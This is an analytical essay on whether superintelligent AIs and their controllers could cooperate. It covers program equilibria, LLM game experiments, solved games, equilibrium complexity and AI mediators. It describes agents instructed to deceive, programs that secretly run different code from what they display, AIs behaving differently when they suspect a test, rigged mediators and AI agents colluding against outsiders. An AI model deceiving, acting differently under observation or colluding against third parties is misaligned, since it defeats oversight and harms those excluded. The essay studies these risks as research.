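Until recently, people had to write the programs in these games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write them. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They removed comments and class names from the code so that the models couldn't guess from names such as "Tit for Tat". The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88.0% of these programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

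Current models understand code much better than those of 2025 did, but even 88% accuracy would be enough to sustain cooperation in the game above. Suppose each player's program cooperates if it judges that the other is a conditional cooperator like itself, and is right with probability *a*. Two of these programs get 1 + 2*a* each. A program that always defects gets 4 − 3*a* against one of them. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if *a* is at least 60%. This assumes that mistakes are random, but a rival could write a program designed to be misread.

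In the second experiment, copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, wrote programs that played games against each other. Every match had ten stages. In each stage, both sides wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each side could read its opponent's previous one and see the results so far. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour.

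The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. They and the score-maximisers took only slight advantage of the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

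This only modestly supports program equilibrium, because both games lasted ten rounds and players could reward or punish each other without reading any code. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that they relied more on the history of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple reciprocal strategies. Players in a contest for superintelligence might not have ten rounds in which to learn.

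### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues studied the one-shot game, with each payoff 1 lower than in our prisoner's dilemma. They rewrote the theory in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. AI models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long. They then worked out the outcome for every pair in a set of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect.

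With full transparency, the game has three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, they always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which they both cooperate 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot at least one-ninth of the time. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs, but about 96% of the populations still cooperate if the answer is the opposite of the one assumed.

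Duclaux and colleagues then reduced the transparency, which they measured as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that a program's information removed. Instead of seeing its opponent's code, each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperated only if there was a high enough probability that its opponent was one of the programs it would cooperate with if it could identify them. When the required probability was 80%, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it.

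When programs required only 50% confidence, between 7% and 14% transparency was enough for cooperation, depending on the kind of information they received, but programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. Partial transparency can therefore support cooperation, but losing a little of it can make cooperation collapse suddenly. These percentages mean little outside the model, because both players know that the opponent is one of eight simple programs, and a superintelligence could submit a different one.

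Real AI systems also acquire their behaviour through gradual training, rather than being short programs that somebody chose from a list. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models this by giving each player a number to adjust. A player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, to a varying degree, on its rival's. By the paper's formula, selfish learning in our prisoner's dilemma starts to move towards cooperation once a player responds to its rival's number at least a third as strongly as to its own. But when the players also had to learn this responsiveness from nothing, they didn't reliably do so. Two AI systems might therefore be able to read each other's code and still never learn to use what they read.

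### Could controllers show each other their code?

To play a program game in practice, a controller would have to reveal a lot about its AI. A rival that sees the weights can copy the AI, which ends the controller's lead, and can search the weights for inputs that would make the AI misbehave. To avoid this, both sides could put their systems on a sealed computer that reports only whether each would cooperate with the other. That computer would be a simple kind of mediator, and both sides would have to trust it.

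Access to the weights might not help much in any case. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network's weights as opaque to other agents, because they are a vast list of numbers and many different lists produce the same behaviour. Even for ordinary code, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. DupocBot defects whenever it finds no proof, so two superintelligences following its rule would end up racing if they were too complicated to prove anything about, even if both meant to cooperate. To get around the opacity of weights, Lin and colleagues have language models write the strategy as readable source code. A controller could similarly keep its AI secret and publish a short program that decides when the AI may, for example, start a new training run, but that program would have to control the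 AI completely.

The rival also needs to know that the published program is the one that will run. If A can display DupocBot and secretly run a program that defects, B learns nothing from the display. Duclaux and colleagues analyze the case where each player can always change what its program does without changing anything the other observes. They prove that, unless the players choose their programs at random, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

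As with inspections of data centres, detection doesn't have to be perfect. In our prisoner's dilemma, A has no reason to make the switch if B has at least a one-in-three chance of discovering it before B's own program acts. But transparency has to be more reliable when the prize is larger. If a lone racer gets 20 instead of 4, because winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the chance of discovery has to be at least 89%.

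Controllers could test each other's systems without reading their code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine an AI that has just received money from another player and must decide whether to give some back. If the other player might have simulated the AI beforehand, the AI can't be sure it isn't in that simulation, which gives it a reason to be generous. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this works only as long as the AI can't tell a test from the real thing. A superintelligence about to win a race would probably have plenty of clues about whether it was being tested.

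Someone could understand a program perfectly and still not know what the people in charge of it will do. A president who can switch off the published program, or order the armed forces to ignore it, can defect in a way the code doesn't show. Critch and colleagues hope to apply the theory to human institutions, which can read each other's rules much as programs read code, but a government can break its own rules in an emergency. To make the program a credible commitment, its controller would have to give up the power to override it, as the American leaders do with Consensus-1.

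## What machines have done when they solved games: checkers, poker and Diplomacy

Players who can read each other's code may face infinitely many equilibria, and they still have to end up in the same one. Computers have solved several games, but that doesn't show that a more capable AI could solve this problem, because people use "solve" for three achievements. A program can find an equilibrium, play so well that no opponent profits at its expense, or bring all the players to a good outcome. In checkers and two-player poker, finding an equilibrium is enough to keep opponents from profiting at the program's expense. In games with more players it isn't, and neither achievement necessarily helps the other players.

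### Games with a safe strategy

Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions. Dozens of computers worked on it almost continuously from 1989 until *Checkers is solved* (2007) reported that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The resulting program, Chinook, can get at least a draw against any opponent with either colour (Associated Press, 2007).

The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, makes such a guarantee possible in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose A and B both play equilibrium strategies, and A earns an average of *v*. B can't gain by switching to another strategy, and A loses only what B gains, so A's strategy earns an average of at least *v* against any opponent.

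Poker is harder to solve because players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to bluff unpredictably. Poker programs learn to do this by playing against themselves and recording the "regret" for each alternative move, which is how much better that move would have done. In a simple version for rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock against paper loses 1 point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won 1, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Next time, the program plays scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third. Over many rounds, its average strategy approaches the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time.

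Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015) that two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes was "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that they had a strategy for playing from the start of the game, though not from every conceivable position. "Essentially" means that the strategy is extremely close to optimal. According to Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)* article, the best possible opponent would win only 0.000986 big blinds per hand from their program, Cepheus. That is about one big blind (a forced bet at the start of a hand) per thousand hands, and luck would hide this advantage for millions of hands.

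Aiming for this kind of safety can be a mistake in a contest over AI, which is not zero-sum. In the trust game with *t* = 2, racing brings at least 1 whatever the rival does, while pausing may bring 0. A program that maximised its guaranteed payoff, as a poker program does, would therefore race. Two such programs would get 1 each, but would get 3 each if both paused.

### Six players and no guarantee

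With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy is no longer safe, because two opponents can hurt a third by changing their play together. If players each compute an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may also not form one. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which every player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. On a clock face, three players are in equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, at 1, 5 and 9, or at any other three evenly spaced hours. If each player chooses one of these equilibria at random and takes a random place in it, they have a 1 in 72 chance of ending up evenly spaced.

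Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat the best human players at six-player poker rather than to find an equilibrium, and their program, Pluribus, succeeded. Pluribus learned its basic strategy from self-play alone in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, it improved on that strategy by searching ahead. It played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is a very high win rate among professionals, although the margin of error is wide.

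The regret method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium in a six-player game, and the experiment did not measure how much an ideal opponent, or two opponents working together, could win from Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them as they gained experience. Neither program came from a method that guarantees an equilibrium. Victories over people are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the bound on Cepheus's losses.

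### What DORA learned from playing itself

Self-play may have worked so well in six-player poker because the game offers few opportunities to cooperate. The board game Diplomacy offers many. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they write their orders down and reveal them simultaneously. Only one player can win outright, by taking 18 centres, but units often need another player's support to advance, so almost everyone needs allies. If nobody wins outright, the players split the score according to how many centres they hold. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%.

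Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA to play without messages and without any human games to learn from. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78%, after an adjustment for luck. (It still wasn't safe. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 86% of the time.)

In seven-player Diplomacy, the researchers had one program play against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

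| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA didn't score well above 14.3% when surrounded by SearchBots, as it should have if it were simply the better player. In Diplomacy, an order to support an attack only works if it matches the attack exactly, so allies need the same habits about who attacks, who supports and where. DORA's habits worked with copies of itself, but not with SearchBot or even another DORA that had trained by the same method from a different random start.

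The researchers also used a similar method to train a program that started from human play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Each program seems to have come close to a different equilibrium, determined largely by where its training began.

People were a somewhat easier test for DORA than SearchBot. In a tournament with 62 human participants, it scored 13%, slightly below average, and ranked 32nd of the 43 players who completed at least five games. The winner was Diplodocus, a program that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, designed to avoid DORA's problem. During self-play, each simulated player tried to maximise

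payoff − λ × (distance from human play)

where the distance measures how far its choices strayed from those of a network trained on human games. A large λ produces a player who acts much as people do, and a small λ produces one who mainly wants to win. Diplodocus expected a mixture of both kinds but used a small λ for its own moves. Its best version scored 27%, although the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best people.

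### CICERO and the value of talking

In ordinary Diplomacy, players also negotiate in private before each turn, and none of their promises are binding. CICERO, a program from Meta, played this version in an online league in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe the program in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. CICERO learned how people play and how they talk about it from 125,261 games that people had played online, about 40,000 of which included messages. On each turn, it predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It then chose a plan that would serve it well if those predictions were right, and wrote messages to fit the plan.

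CICERO used other players' promises to predict their moves, but it also accounted for whether they would gain by breaking those promises. Its own messages were largely honest because it based them on the moves it planned to make. It updated those plans whenever it sent or received a message.

Over 40 games of Diplomacy, CICERO scored an average of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It evaluated messages only in terms of the current turn and had no explicit model of how a conversation might affect a relationship later in the game.

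The seven scores in a game of Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so every point CICERO gained came from another player. The moves it proposed helped its allies at the expense of the remaining players. In checkers and poker, too, one player's gain is another's loss. These games can test whether a program plays well for itself, but not whether it can lead all the players to a better outcome, which is what the controllers of superintelligent AI would need.

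### Language models in games with mixed motives

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France in 20 games against the same opponents. Larger models tended to score higher. Between 6% and 14% of orders contained errors, but this error rate is a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026.

The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2. When players could negotiate, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a difference that could easily be chance. Without negotiation, its lead grew to 3.1 points. The paper suggests that o3 played more strongly when it had no negotiated obligations. If so, making agreements and using force are partly separate skills, and a model's score may depend on which one the rules reward.

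*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) argues that success in Diplomacy depends more on raw planning than on coordination because the game is so complicated. It introduces a simpler game of conquest in which language models can form and abandon temporary alliances. Military simulations are closer to a contest over AI than these games are. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies of language models in war games often found a strong tendency to escalate, with large differences between models.

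Models also have trouble with partners unlike themselves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which studies groups of models that must avert a shared loss, cites an earlier finding that repeated play does less to sustain cooperation when the players differ. It also describes an experiment in which models wrote strategies for a similar group game. When players imitated the highest-earning strategies, larger groups ended up with selfish strategies and low payoffs for everyone. This effect of group size is a worse sign for a race among many companies than for a standoff between two states.

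### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

If DORA and Pluribus found approximate equilibria at all, they did so by trial and error. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find one. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Nobody knows of a method that finds an equilibrium this fast in every two-player game.

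Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. The standard example of a PPAD problem is finding a dead end in a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. If you start at a junction with a street out but none in and follow the streets, you must eventually reach a dead end. But a network that takes only a page or so to describe can have 2^100 junctions, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Similarly, an equilibrium certainly exists, but the search for it may be extremely long.

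*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that finding an exact equilibrium with three players is complete for another complexity class, FIXP. The probabilities in such an equilibrium can be irrational numbers, which a computer can't write out in full.

An approximate equilibrium would often be good enough, but close approximations are hard to find too. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. For two-player games, the best polynomial-time method it reports finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching. That standard is loose enough to count mutual pausing as an approximate equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma with *t* = 4, even though each side has a clear reason to race. A player who breaks the pause gains 1 on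 a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.25 after rescaling. The paper also proves that with enough players, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed level of accuracy, however loose, if a standard assumption about PPAD is true.

Controllers would presumably want a good equilibrium, which is even harder to find. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least a certain payoff. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. One way to prove such a result is to turn a puzzle into a game that always has a poor equilibrium and has a good one exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A quick way to tell whether the good equilibrium exists would then also show whether the puzzle is solvable.

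Finding an equilibrium can be harder if it must also be stable. Mathematicians assign most equilibria an index of +1 or −1. In the trust game, mutual pausing and mutual racing both have an index of +1, while the fragile equilibrium in which both players randomise has an index of −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that requiring a positive index makes the problem complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and may be harder.

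### What changed in 2026

These classifications are theorems, so they still hold. But AI could overturn the belief that the problems in these classes have no fast solution. In 2026 it overturned a related belief, the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Deng and colleagues cite papers by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude that refute it.

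The new methods reduce the exponent in the running time by only a modest factor, so equilibria remain hard to find. The assumption behind the work of Deng and colleagues already allows for savings of that size. If the exponent fell from 1,000 to 100, for example, the calculation would still take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30.

Other results from 2026 strengthen the case that these problems are hard. OpenAI proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Earlier researchers had shown that if the conjecture was true, then in some games with many players it is hard even to find strategies that leave most players nearly satisfied. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle P versus NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would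 show that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell, for every game, whether a good equilibrium exists.

### One particular game

All of these results are worst-case limits on methods that have to work on every game, including any that a superintelligence invents, but a superintelligence would face one game at a time. Anyone can find the equilibria of the pause-or-race table by hand, and Chinook shows that even an enormous game can be solvable if it has the right structure. The hardness results therefore can't show that a superintelligence would fail to find an equilibrium in the contest over AI, but they do mean that nobody can assume it would succeed just because it is superintelligent.

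The real contest also differs from checkers because nobody has a list of the payoffs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that in an equilibrium where players randomise, the probabilities with which each player chooses its moves depend on the other's payoffs rather than its own. So a government that knows exactly what it wants but not what its rival wants can't calculate even its own part of the equilibrium.

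The players could try to learn about each other by playing repeatedly. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) describes a proof by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein that no method of learning from earlier rounds quickly reaches even an approximate equilibrium in every game. Players would have to exchange too much information. If a hundred players each have two options, there are 2^100 possible outcomes, and each player may value every one differently. Faster computers don't reduce the amount of information needed, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption that an AI might refute. The computer scientist Noam Nisan points out in the article that anyone who expects players to find an equilibrium easily has to explain what is special about their game. That may not be difficult for a contest with only a few controllers, since they have far fewer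 outcomes to consider.

### Which equilibrium the others will play

A superintelligence that knows all the payoffs and has found every equilibrium of the trust game with *t* = 2 still has to judge whether the other side is at least 50% likely to pause. More calculation won't necessarily reveal that probability, because the payoffs are consistent with either outcome. In their work on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues likewise write that self-play doesn't guarantee good results with human partners "even with *infinite* compute and memory".

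The problem remains if the other players are AIs too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models from several providers on a range of games, including two stag hunts. In the standard version, a player should hunt the stag only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other will, and in the riskier version, at least three quarters sure. The models became more alike in how they compete but still differed in how they cooperate. Two companies' models could therefore play poker the same way and still fail to cooperate in a stag hunt.

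A superintelligence would have to estimate the missing probability from evidence about the other players, such as their past behaviour, messages or code, but it could also try to change it. CICERO did both on a small scale by studying how people play and then talking them into joint plans. A much more persuasive AI might convince a rival to pause, or commit itself so visibly that the rival's best reply was obvious. But this would work only if its rivals listened and believed it, and they might be trying to steer it toward a different equilibrium.

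## One AI acting for several parties

Rivals have little reason to trust the advice of an AI that works for one side, but they might listen to one that works for all of them. Game theorists use the term "mediator" for a trusted party or machine that recommends actions to several players or acts on their behalf. Even a mediator that can only make suggestions improves the outcomes of some games.

### A mediator that only recommends

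Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses this version of chicken, in which daring corresponds to racing and yielding to pausing:

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the players randomise independently, they are in equilibrium when each yields two thirds of the time. Yielding then earns an average of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2, or about 4.67, and daring earns the same average, 2/3 × 7. But one time in nine, both players dare and get nothing.

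Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three peaceful outcomes, each with probability one third, and tells each player only its own part. If both obey, each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, and they never both dare. We can check that each would want to obey if it expects the other to:

- A player who is told to dare knows that the other will yield. Daring brings 7 and yielding would bring 6.
- A player who is told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and daring would bring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

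Neither gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a way of drawing suggestions such that no player who knows only its own suggestion can gain by departing from it while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' suggestions are independent of one another.

The mediator has to keep each player's instruction secret from the other, because a player who was told to yield and learned that the other was too would dare and get 7. Tossing a coin in public to decide who dares needs no secrecy, but it gives each player an average of only 4.5, less than they get by randomising independently. A mediator can raise the average from 5 to 5.25 by picking "both yield" half the time and each of the two outcomes in which only one player dares a quarter of the time. That is the most it can achieve while treating the players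 equally, because a player who is told to yield then does equally well by daring.

None of this takes much intelligence, since an honest dealer with three cards could do it. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, because the conditions for each party to follow its recommendation are linear inequalities.

But a mediator's advice works only if the players expect each other to take it. A player told to dare should do so only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will yield. And Aumann points out that suggestions are useless in a prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason that promises are.

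### A mediator that can act

A prisoner's dilemma needs a stronger mediator, one that can make moves for players who delegate their decision to it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with *t* = 4, suppose the mediator announces that it will pause for both players if both delegate, and will race for a player who delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| | B delegates | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
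| A delegates | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A pauses | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Delegating is at least as good for A as any other choice, whatever B does. But both players racing is still an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent races gets a payoff of 1 whether or not it delegates.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this kind of mediator on six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games where private and common interests conflict. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate, the models averaged 0.07 without help. The average rose to 0.59 when they played repeatedly against the same opponent, 0.70 with a mediator, and 0.80 with contracts that made payments depend on players' moves.

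The models designed the mediators and voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma and one other game, everyone delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators. GPT-4o, the oldest model, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator and scored 0.24. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switch to more successful models, the score with a mediator rose to 1.00, so selfish competition strengthened cooperation.

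This is good evidence that language models can understand and use a mediator, but the experiment's software guaranteed that the mediator would follow its plan exactly. Nobody could attack the mediator, or delegate a decision to it and then take the decision back. For a similar guarantee, two states would have to give a mediator real control of their data centres, which would make it much like Consensus-1, the enforcer in the AI Futures Project's scenarios.

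The parties could hand over control to the AI gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe "disarmament" in games, where players take turns giving up options, and each waits for proof of the other's last step before taking its own. The steps have to be arranged so that neither side ever gains by stopping. Such a sequence does not always exist, and determining whether a given game has one is NP-hard.

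### One machine, two owners

The parties could build one AI together instead of two AIs and a mediator. An example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows why they might. Two AIs provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower choice sets the quality of the service. Each AI's score is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level or 2 for a tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an AI that drops to 6 gets 10. Dropping one level below the other AI raises an AI's score in the same way from any tie above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. With more levels, the result is the same even if the bonus is tiny compared with the value of good service. A single AI acting for both parties would choose 7.

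A joint AI needs a rule for what to do when its owners disagree. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two owners, who might be nations, with different goals and different beliefs about the world. Critch proves that the AI can give each owner's goals a fixed weight and maximise the weighted total if the owners have the same beliefs, but that this rule can otherwise leave both expecting less than they could have had. To be Pareto-optimal, the AI must evaluate how well an action serves each owner using that owner's own beliefs, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to whatever the AI observes.

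Suppose A and B start with equal weights of 0.5, and the machine observes something to which A had given a probability of 0.9 and B 0.3. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to add up to 1. After a second observation with the same probabilities, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its predictions.

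B might agree to this because it amounts to a bet that both expect to win. In Critch's example, a robot can give a whole cake to either owner or split it. A whole cake is worth 30 to its recipient, half a cake is worth 20 and no cake is worth 0. The owners disagree about whether the cake will look red or green to the robot's camera. If A thinks red is 90% likely and B thinks it is 30% likely, they can agree that A gets the cake if it looks red and B gets it if it looks green. A then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and B expects 0.7 × 30 = 21. Both prefer this to splitting the cake, which is worth 20 to each. (In Critch's version, B thinks red is only 10% likely, so both expect 27.)

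If the cake looks red, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Giving A the whole cake then scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, while splitting it scores 20, so the machine gives A everything.

At that point B may want to leave. Suppose B could take back its share of the computing power and build its own AI, and that a break-up would be worth 10 to each owner. B would then do better by leaving than by staying and getting nothing. If both owners foresee that the loser will leave, each expects 10 from the bet, half of what each would get by always sharing.

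One solution is to make leaving impossible, which requires an enforcer stronger than either owner. Another is to make a smaller bet. If the machine has many cakes to divide, it can give half of them to the winner and split the rest equally. The loser then averages 10 per cake and has nothing to gain by leaving, while the winner averages 25. Before the observation, A expects 23.5 and B expects 20.5, so both still prefer the bet to equal shares. But the loser's alternative may improve as AI gets cheaper to build, and the machine would then have to offer the loser more. The owners' alternatives to cooperation are the first item on Critch's list of problems the theorem leaves open.

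Critch's result also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A superintelligent machine might give them enough evidence to agree before they signed, in which case the weights would never change. If they still disagreed, each would have a reason to tamper with the machine's sensors, since an owner who controls what the machine observes can gain control of it.

### What each side keeps secret

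Suppose a leading state would halt its AI project for a price, and a rival would pay it to do so. Only the leader knows the least it would accept, and only the rival knows the most it would pay. They should make a deal whenever the rival's figure is higher than the leader's. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no method of bargaining can guarantee this if:

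- each side's figure could lie anywhere within some range, independently of the other's, and the two ranges overlap;
- both sides are risk neutral and can pay in money;
- either side can refuse to take part once it knows its own figure;
- no outsider adds money.

The theorem applies to every mediator, however intelligent. A mediator to whom both sides report their figures honestly can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining process, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that no honest-reporting scheme meets all the conditions.

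If the rival pays the leader's figure and the leader receives the rival's, neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But the leader then receives more than the rival pays, and someone has to cover the difference. If each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the difference averages 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

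Without a subsidy, the best possible method in this case produces a deal only if the two figures are at least 1/4 apart. In one such method, each side names a price, and if the rival's is higher, they settle halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a leader that would accept 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a rival that would pay 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they fail to agree, although both would have gained from a price of 0.5. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84% of the possible gains. That loss is tolerable in an ordinary market, but less so if the alternative to a deal is a race or a war.

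*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) includes international agreements on linked policies among the negotiations that private information can hinder. But the theorem's conditions may not all hold for a contest over AI. If both sides are certain to gain from a deal, a mediator can name a price that both will always accept. In the earlier example of a possible war, B did not know whether A was strong or weak and made a low offer that carried a 50% risk of war. A mediator could instead propose an equal split, which A would accept whether it was strong or weak. B would also accept, since half the prize is better than the 0.44 it would expect from fighting. But B expects 0.54 from making its own low offer, so it might refuse to use the mediator.

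Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient deals also become possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, which is plausible when they are bargaining over catastrophe. Efficient bargaining is possible without a subsidy if the parties can't withdraw after learning their own figures, so enforcement would help if states signed before they knew who was ahead. In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that efficiency is also possible if the parties start with equal shares of what they are dividing. A project that two states own jointly from the start should therefore be easier to bargain over than a lead that one of them already holds.

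A superintelligent mediator could reduce private information. It could audit computing power and research, and predict from past behaviour what each government would accept. It would probably find it harder to measure how much a president fears extinction compared with defeat, especially if the president knew that the answer would affect the terms of the deal.

### Choosing the weights

Even if the owners had no secrets, they would still have to choose the initial weights for their joint machine. Pareto optimality doesn't determine these weights, because a machine that serves one owner and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, as Critch notes. In the cake example, the machine splits the cake if A's weight is between one third and two thirds, but gives A all of it if the weight is slightly above two thirds. The owners could therefore fight over a one-percentage-point difference in weight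 even if they agreed on almost everything else.

With better prediction, the owners would know what each set of weights would lead to. This might end some disputes that rest on misunderstandings, but each owner would also know exactly how much it stood to lose by giving way. Audits could confirm that the machine uses the agreed weights, and enforcement could stop an owner from changing them later, but neither can determine what the weights should be. Each owner also has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do on its own, to get a higher weight. Audits could limit that, at least for claims about chips and weapons.

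### People outside the agreement

The machine in Critch's theorem is Pareto-optimal only for its owners. If it gave no weight to a third country's goals and could make each of its two owners 1 unit better off by making that country 5 units worse off, it would have to do so. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could also help AI agents collude at other people's expense. Any two parties may do better by excluding the third, as with the three insiders dividing a prize.

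A superintelligent machine could know in detail what outsiders want, but this gives it no reason to act on their wishes. Enforcing the owners' agreement can hurt outsiders, because they can no longer win over one of the owners. Audits that outsiders can read would help more, since they would reveal a harmful agreement in time to resist it. The surest remedy is to include more parties, but this makes bargaining harder. Safety from a runaway AI is a public good, meaning everyone benefits no matter who provides it, and private information does more damage to bargaining over public goods as the number of parties grows.

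### Who built the mediator?

The mediator in the game of chicken has to keep its draws secret, which makes it easy to rig. Suppose it claims to pick the three peaceful outcomes with equal probability, but its builder has programmed it to tell A to dare half the time and B only a sixth of the time. A then averages 5.83 and B 4.17, which is less than B would get if both players randomised independently.

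B can't protect itself by disobeying the mediator, even if B knows about the bias. When the mediator tells B to yield, A will dare 60% of the time, so B gets 3.6 on average by yielding and 2.8 by daring. If the players use the mediator only once, B can't detect the bias from the mediator's advice, so B has to inspect the mediator beforehand.

Both sides could inspect a short program that deals cards, and each could supply part of the random number it uses. An AI that also works out the payoffs and designs the plan would be much harder to inspect. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Palomo Hernández that an AI mediator's goals, training data and method of combining opinions all reflect judgements about what deliberation is for. A mediator built in California and trained mostly on English text might seem neutral to its builders but not to Beijing.

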